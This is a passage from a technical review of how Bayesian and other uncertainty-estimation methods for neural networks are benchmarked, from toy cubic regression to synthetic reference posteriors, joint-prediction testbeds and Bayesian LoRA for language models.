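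The quartic networks contain only ordinary layers and ReLU units, so they could not have triggered the pooling error or Marabou's faults, which appeared with other kinds of layers and units. They also don't use exponentials or other functions from the C mathematics library, although 66 of CBMC's 121 false alarms came from the tests of mathematical and activation functions. The networks are too small to show how well a verifier scales, since the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million weights.

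A single input does not rule out hidden counterexamples, however. Three extra hidden units can add a narrow spike to any one-input network:

$$k\bigl[\max(0,\, x - a) - 2\max(0,\, x - a - \delta) + \max(0,\, x - a - 2\delta)\bigr].$$

The spike is zero outside the interval from $a$ to $a + 2\delta$ and reaches $k\delta$ in the middle. If $\delta$ is 0.000005, a random input from an interval of width 0.1 that contains the spike lands on it on average once in 10,000 tries, and the slope of the network elsewhere does not reveal it. Someone who chose $k$ large enough for the spike to break the tolerance would know the correct verdict without a scan.

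Tests with fixed weights also don't cover the merging of overlapping boxes, the step that failed in the 2020 BNN code. Checking that step against a known answer requires random weights. The two-weight network would work because its probabilistic safety is known.

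## Do results on toy regression carry over to realistic models?

Even the small network usually used for the noisy cubic task has far more weights than training points, as in large-scale learning. It has 301 weights for 20 points, or about 15 per point, while a plain digit classifier with 1.3 million weights and 60,000 training images has about 22 per image. However, the absolute size of a network also matters.

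Realistic problems also differ from toy regression in more fundamental ways. With many inputs, two random points are rarely close together, and a new point can combine values in an unusual way without being far from the training data. Researchers also can't be sure that their model contains the true function, and they usually have no exact posterior for comparison. In 2021, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* applied HMC to much larger networks, but such runs still require a lot of computation, so most studies of realistic problems don't include them.

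### Real inputs with invented outcomes

One way to get a posterior for a realistic problem is to keep the inputs of a real dataset and replace only the outcomes. Wizgall and colleagues did this with 13 public datasets, which have between 4 and 21 inputs and include the ingredients of concrete and the chemistry of white wine. They built each task as follows:

1. Choose a prior over functions. It is a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees, or a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.
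2. Draw one function from this prior and treat it as the truth.
3. Compute its values at the real training inputs and add Gaussian noise of known variance.
4. Update the same prior on these data and draw 1,000 functions from the posterior.

The result, called the reference posterior, matches the process that generated the data, so only a coding error or poor sampling could make it wrong. Wizgall and colleagues tested for both with simulation-based calibration, and the 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time for all three kinds of prior. For the BNN, they also discarded any run in which $\hat R$ for the function's value exceeded 1.05 at any evaluation point, which removed 5% to 9% of runs.

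They then needed a definition of what an uncertainty estimate should equal. Their answer is posterior risk, the expected loss of a method's prediction over all the functions that are still plausible under the reference posterior. For squared error, a prediction $\hat a(x)$ has the posterior risk

$$R(x) = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ref}} f(x)}_{\text{reference variance}} + \underbrace{\bigl(\hat a(x) - m_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}},$$

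where $m_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the mean of the reference posterior. The noise is the aleatoric part. The reference variance and the deployment gap together make up the epistemic part. The reference variance is the same for every method, because it depends only on the prior and the data. The deployment gap is the method's own error, and it disappears if the method uses the right prior and exact inference.

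The cubic at x = 6 shows how far a method's own estimate can be from this target. Suppose the reference posterior comes from the four-weight polynomial and is centred on the true value of 216, with a variance of 143. The other two predictions are those used earlier for a ReLU network and a straight line.

| Model | Prediction | Noise | Reference variance | Deployment gap | Posterior risk | Model's own epistemic variance |
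|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 216 | 9 | 143 | 0 | 152 | 143 |
| ReLU network | 160 | 9 | 143 | 3,136 | 3,288 | 400 |
| Straight line | 58 | 9 | 143 | 24,964 | 25,116 | 3.5 |

The straight-line model has the largest posterior risk but by far the smallest estimated uncertainty, because its posterior does not reflect that the model is misspecified (it cannot represent the true function).

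Posterior risk includes the reference variance even when a prediction is right by luck, as in the gap of the 0.1x³ experiment. Measuring each prediction's error against the one true function would be simpler, but it would count such lucky guesses as certain.

### Seventeen methods on 312 tasks

Wizgall and colleagues combined the 13 datasets and three priors with four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training inputs. The noise was constant, rose steadily in one direction, was high in two separate regions, or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the outermost fifth of the data. They repeated each of the resulting 312 tasks with 10 random seeds.

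They tested 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method on the log-likelihood of held-out outcomes, which does not reward a correct split between noise and lack of knowledge. Then they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method's estimates ranked the test inputs. The correlation is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one.

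The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and SNGP-Het agreed best with both targets. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the function and another to the noise. SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network whose layers can stretch distances only by a limited amount. The two worst methods were deep evidential regression, as its failures on the cubic would suggest, and a method that trains a second network to predict the errors of the first.

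Every method's epistemic estimates followed the reference variance more closely than the full epistemic target. This is expected, since most methods cannot estimate their own deployment gap.

A rank correlation, like the proxies in Klein's benchmark, does not depend on the size of the estimates. The benchmark can therefore help someone choose a method for finding the most doubtful cases, but it can't show whether an error bar has the right width.

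Wizgall and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods depended little on the prior, which is their most relevant result for toy benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Across the three priors, W was 0.81 for epistemic and 0.93 for aleatoric uncertainty. These values slightly overstate the agreement, because three unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.33. A W of 0.81 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72 between pairs of rankings. Across the 13 datasets, W was 0.78 for epistemic uncertainty, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.76.

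Methods ranked better when the true function came from a prior like their own. Tree ensembles averaged rank 9.0 under the tree prior and 12.8 otherwise, while neural networks and Gaussian processes improved by less than one rank under theirs. The three best and two worst methods were the same under every prior. Testing on a single kind of function can therefore misplace a method by several ranks, but in this benchmark it would still have separated the best methods from the worst.

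The choice of priors limits this conclusion. The BNN prior has only 50 hidden units because near-exact inference for larger networks takes too much computation, and Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce smoother functions than a larger network would. A BNN with this scaling also approaches a Gaussian process as it gets wider, so two of the three priors are similar in kind. Because the outcomes are still synthetic, the benchmark shows that rankings hold up with realistic inputs, but not that real outcomes behave like draws from any of these priors.

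### A problem with learned features

Deep kernel learning also puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network, but its epistemic correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.65 for SNGP-Het. A likely reason is feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to almost the same features as a training point. The Gaussian process then gives both inputs almost the same uncertainty. The neural linear models in the gap experiments had a similar weakness.

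Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight neural-network methods with the same limit on stretching that SNGP-Het uses. For the four methods that read their epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network, the correlation with the epistemic target rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, a more ordinary penalty on large weights, gave at most half that gain. The limit made no difference for ensembles and dropout, which measure disagreement between networks. For two versions of the Laplace approximation, it helped more in deeper networks, which had distorted distances the most without it. A network with one hidden layer, fitted to a cubic, can't be used to study how this distortion grows with depth.

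The benchmark also shows that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, because noisy observations constrain a function less. A high correlation between a method's two estimates is therefore not always a failure to separate them, although researchers often treat it as one. The noise and the reference variance had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation between an ensemble's estimates was slightly lower, at 0.36. For an evidential method based on trees it was 1.00, which means that the two estimates ranked the inputs in the same order.

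### Red wine and white wine

On a one-dimensional task, an input unlike the training data is either outside their range or in a gap, so it is some distance from the nearest training point. Wizgall and colleagues tested a case where distance is not a reliable guide. They checked whether methods trained on white-wine data gave higher epistemic uncertainty estimates for red wines, which were described by the same 11 chemical measurements.

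As a group, red wines are far from white wines, and distance from the training data was enough to separate the two with an AUROC of 0.982. About 134 wines of each colour were then selected so that both groups had the same distribution of distances. The remaining red wines differ from the white wines in how their measurements combine, with less sulfur dioxide but higher acidity and pH.

| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distances | Typical epistemic variance of red relative to white, equal distances |
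|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 | 1.49 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.960 | 0.639 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 | 1.27 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 | 1.05 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.85 |
| Distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 | – |
| Reference variance | 0.986 | 0.643 | 1.36 |

The last column and last row use only the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, where the exact posterior is available. On all wines, the ranking by AUROC was close to the ranking on the main benchmark, with a W of 0.89, where 0.5 means no relationship between two rankings. With equal distances, W fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

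VLGP and SNGP-Het, the best methods on the main benchmark, either hardly raised their uncertainty estimates for the unusual red wines or lowered them, while the ensembles raised theirs. With distance held constant, however, VLGP followed the reference variance much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.37 for the deep ensemble. A method can therefore capture most of the variation in variance and still miss the increase on a new kind of input.

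The reference variance separated red wines from white ones with an AUROC of only 0.643, while a classifier trained on examples of both colours reached 0.954. The colours were therefore easy to tell apart, but even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not have separated them well, because many of the red wines were no harder to predict than the white ones. This result comes from a single shift with few wines, and Wizgall and colleagues present it as an illustration.

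### A good estimate for which purpose?

The wine result is one example of a more general disagreement. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual tests of epistemic uncertainty reward the same thing. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the extra expected loss of a prediction compared with the best possible prediction at that input. For squared error, regret is the squared distance between the prediction and the true curve.

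They worked out the ideal score for each test:

| Task | What to do with high-scoring inputs | What the ideal score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Decline to predict, to keep losses low | Noise plus regret |
| Regret task | Decline to predict, to keep avoidable losses low | Regret |
| OOD detection | Flag as unfamiliar | How much more common the input is outside the training distribution than inside it |
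| Active learning | Request a label | How much the label would improve the retrained model overall |

The ideal score for OOD detection depends only on where inputs occur, not on how hard the function is to learn there. In active learning, a badly predicted input may be a poor choice to label if few others resemble it, since its label would improve hardly any other predictions.

Paplhám and colleagues show the difference in one dimension, using the rapidly waving sine curve on which the deep ensemble had mistaken its own errors for noise. They included a region with fast waves and little noise, one with few training points and one with a lot of noise, and fitted a simple regression model once. Because they knew everything about the problem, they could compute each ideal score exactly and mark the 20% of inputs with the highest values. For selective prediction these inputs were in the noisy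 region, for the regret task they were where the model was wrong, and for OOD detection they were in the region with few training points. For two versions of active learning, the marked inputs were different again. The conflict between the tests therefore does not come from scale or from poor approximations.

Paplhám and colleagues also proved that selective prediction and the regret task are the ends of a single scale. If $A$ is the noise part of the expected loss and $E$ is the regret, the best rule for limiting both total and avoidable losses rejects inputs with a high value of

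$$(1 - \lambda)A + \lambda E, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Suppose one input has a noise part of 9 and a regret of 1, and another has a noise part of 1 and a regret of 4. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the rule rejects the first input first, because its total is 10 and the other's is 5. With $\lambda = 1$, it rejects the second input first. The order changes at $\lambda = 8/11$ (about 0.73).

To see whether rankings on real data also disagree, they needed images whose ambiguity had been measured. Most image collections have one label per picture, which does not show how ambiguous the picture is. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and they treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability. They also used DCIC, a suite of eight image collections, and APPA-REAL, in which people guess the ages of faces. They ranked 14 methods by each test and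 compared the rankings.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret task with two random seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret task and OOD detection, similar / very different images | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Regret task and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret task and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Method rankings on the regret task were mostly stable across seeds but showed little correlation with rankings on active learning. With only 14 methods, a correlation must be above roughly 0.5 to be clearly different from zero, so these small values are compatible with no relationship or a weak one. The regret rankings agreed strongly with those for selective prediction, partly because the inputs with the highest total loss also had the highest regret in most of the datasets. In one dataset of tree photographs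 where this was less true, the agreement fell to 0.25.

Even when Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which DCIC images to label for active learning, the resulting networks were about as accurate as with random choices, or less accurate. Choosing images by ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, generally worked better.

Regret here is the distance from the votes of human annotators. It includes errors from a network that is too simple or poorly trained, so it is broader than the spread of a posterior. Still, a convincing uncertainty band on a cubic does not show that a method will be good at active learning or at detecting unfamiliar images. These are different tasks, and even on real data, success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

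### Predicting several outcomes at once

It takes several outcomes, considered together, to show whether a forecast correctly divides its uncertainty between chance and lack of knowledge. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. For a single toss, the correct forecast for either coin is a 50% chance of heads. For two tosses, the forecast for the fair coin gives each of the four possible results a 25% chance, while the forecast for the other coin gives two heads and two tails a 50% chance each.

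The same idea applies to regression. In the earlier example, a total variance of 16 is split into 10 for noise and 6 for uncertainty about the function, or the other way round. Two measurements at the same input share the uncertainty about the function but not the noise. Their predicted correlation is therefore 6/16 = 0.375 under the first split and 10/16 = 0.625 under the second, and the predicted variance of their difference is 20 and 12, respectively.

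The Neural Testbed applies this test to classification. For each problem, a program draws a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and uses it to assign one of two labels to random points. The method being tested trains on up to 1,000 of these points. It then predicts either one new label or ten together. The loss for $\tau$ labels is the average of

$$\log \frac{p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau \mid \text{true network})}{\hat p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau)},$$

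so a lower value is better. A fresh random network for each problem also avoids the noisy cubic's dependence on one fixed curve.

| Method | Loss for one label | Loss for ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
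| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods hardly differ for one label. For ten, the improved ensemble and Langevin sampling are far ahead, while the deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop are no better than a single ordinary network. The improved ensemble adds a fixed random function to each of its networks, which keeps their predictions different where there are no data. Langevin sampling, the method closest to exact inference, scored best but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods, even on this small problem.

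Osband and colleagues then tested whether the results predict how well a method makes decisions. They gave each method except Langevin sampling a series of 50,000 decisions with 1,000 possible actions, each described by 50 numbers, and the method had to learn which actions gave the highest reward. The loss for ten labels had a correlation of 0.69 with the total reward that a method missed, compared with −0.12 for the loss for one label. When the random networks had other activation functions or between 5 and 100 units per layer, the rankings by ten-label loss stayed much the same, while those by one-label loss sometimes reversed.

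### From two inputs to thousands

The original test stops working as the number of input dimensions grows. Ten random points in two dimensions are often close enough for their labels to depend on the same features of the unknown function. In a hundred dimensions, the points are practically unrelated, so a joint forecast amounts to ten separate ones. Similarly, ten tosses of coins drawn at random with replacement from a bag of ten almost always repeat a coin. With a bag of 1,000, a repeat occurs only about 4% of the time, and without one, no toss provides information about another.

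Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that, with a simple linear classifier and five or more input variables, even a joint forecast of 10,000 labels was not enough to give the ideal method half the loss of one that always predicted 50%. Their solution, dyadic sampling, picks two random points and draws all ten test points from those two. Each point then appears several times, and the test separates the methods again with 100 input variables.

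They used this version to compare the testbed with ten real datasets, ranging from measurements of 120 irises to small photographs with 3,072 inputs. Again, the methods performed about equally on single predictions but very differently on joint ones. Across seven methods, loss on the testbed correlated at 0.94 with loss on real data (uncertainty range 0.86 to 0.99). This is the most direct evidence that rankings on synthetic problems can carry over to real data.

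The evidence is limited because the researchers chose datasets that suit a network with two hidden layers, left out ImageNet and language modelling, and tuned every method separately for each dataset. The test also treats each real example's single label as certain, so an image that appears five times in a test has the same label every time. If two methods both give that label a probability of 50%, the one that attributes its doubt to noise gives the five identical labels a joint probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the one that attributes it to lack of knowledge gives them 50%. The test on real data therefore rewards methods that attribute all doubt to lack of knowledge. This is reasonable for clearly written digits but less so for the collection's wine ratings, which are partly a matter of taste.

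A toy result can carry over to higher dimensions even when the original test suggests otherwise, as happened with random prior functions. In two dimensions, they helped mainly when there were few training points. In higher dimensions, the original test showed no benefit, but dyadic sampling revealed a large one. The more input dimensions there were, the more training points it took for this benefit to disappear.

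### Larger networks, less disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* that epistemic uncertainty often falls as networks get larger, even though more weights should leave more ways to fit the same data and so raise it. They varied network width and training set size, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, wider networks gave lower epistemic uncertainty for the same training set. On the small photographs of CIFAR10, uncertainty was lowest for large networks trained on very little data, where it should have been highest. Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

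Under the same conditions, ensembles trained on CIFAR10 assigned less epistemic uncertainty to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR10 test images, so detecting unfamiliar images with this estimate would have done worse than chance. Detection worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced a similar collapse in a toy regression with four points from a sine curve. He grouped small networks into ten ensembles, averaged the predictions within each, and treated the disagreement between the averages as the epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty shrank towards zero as the size of each ensemble grew from 1 to 64 networks.

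A short calculation for regression explains the result. If individual networks disagree with a variance of $v$, averages of $M$ independent networks disagree with a variance of only $v/M$:

$$v = \underbrace{\frac{v}{M}}_{\text{between ensembles}} + \underbrace{\Bigl(1 - \frac1M\Bigr) v}_{\text{within ensembles}}.$$

The standard deviation between ensembles of 64 networks is an eighth of the standard deviation between single networks, even though there are still only four data points and the curve is just as uncertain. The estimate is smaller because it leaves out the disagreement between networks within each ensemble.

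Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over its own parts in the same way. If so, several wide networks would agree for the same reason that several large ensembles do. He found that on MNIST, disagreement fell as width increased while accuracy stayed stable, and that splitting a large trained network into varied smaller ones recovered some of the lost uncertainty. He accepts that other explanations could fit these results.

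In his MNIST experiment, detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly as width increased, although the uncertainty values shrank, as did the difference between those for familiar and unfamiliar images. A benchmark based on rank correlation would not detect this shrinkage, because the order of the inputs was preserved.

Fellaji and Pennerath call the collapse an issue of Bayesian neural networks, but ensembles and dropout only approximate the posterior. The infinitely wide network that Foong, Burt and colleagues tested with exact inference kept its uncertainty between clusters, which suggests that the approximations cause the collapse. Repeating the noisy cubic task with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units would be an easy way to look for the collapse, since a toy comparison at one width would not reveal it.

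### Language models

A language model has far too many weights for any of the usual methods to treat them all as uncertain. Researchers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, they have 16,000 entries instead of a million. Bayesian versions put a distribution on the entries of one or both matrices. The resulting epistemic uncertainty covers only what the model learned in this last stage of training, because the original weights keep their single values.

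*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on models that also accept images. Most of the methods are familiar from toy regression, including the Laplace approximation, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a version of Bayes by Backprop that gives each entry of $A$ an independent Gaussian.

On the multiple-choice questions that most earlier studies used, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was often competitive. It adjusts the confidence of all a model's answers using a single number chosen on held-out questions. It is not Bayesian and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty. Its success reflects the nature of the test more than the quality of the other methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, adaptation raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the model had little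 left to learn and the test mostly measured calibration on familiar material. In another experiment, the performance of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

Other tasks leave more room for Bayesian methods to make a difference. On MathVerse, which combines mathematical problems with diagrams, ordinary adaptation raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, while the average log-likelihood fell from −1.75 to −4.76. This means that the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct answer fell from about 17% to less than 1%. The model became far more confident but barely more accurate, which is the kind of failure that Bayesian methods are supposed to prevent.

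Computation also affects which methods people can use. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble needs about three times the peak memory of ordinary adaptation, and that Bayes by Backprop takes about four times as long to train. It reports that its own method needs almost no extra memory and 23% more training time. On the cubic, training times differ only by seconds, so toy rankings rarely take computation into account.

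No study seems to rank the same methods on both toy regression and language models, so nobody knows whether small-scale rankings hold for language models. The convergence with more data is consistent with the toy results. The benchmark's Circuit Logic task would be a closer counterpart to the gap test, since a model can train on drawings of logic circuits and then be tested on the same problems written as formulas. But the benchmark includes neither HMC nor another near-exact reference for the distribution over $A$ and $B$. Even a clear winner on log-likelihood could have won through overconfidence, as probabilistic backpropagation did on the 0.1x³ task.
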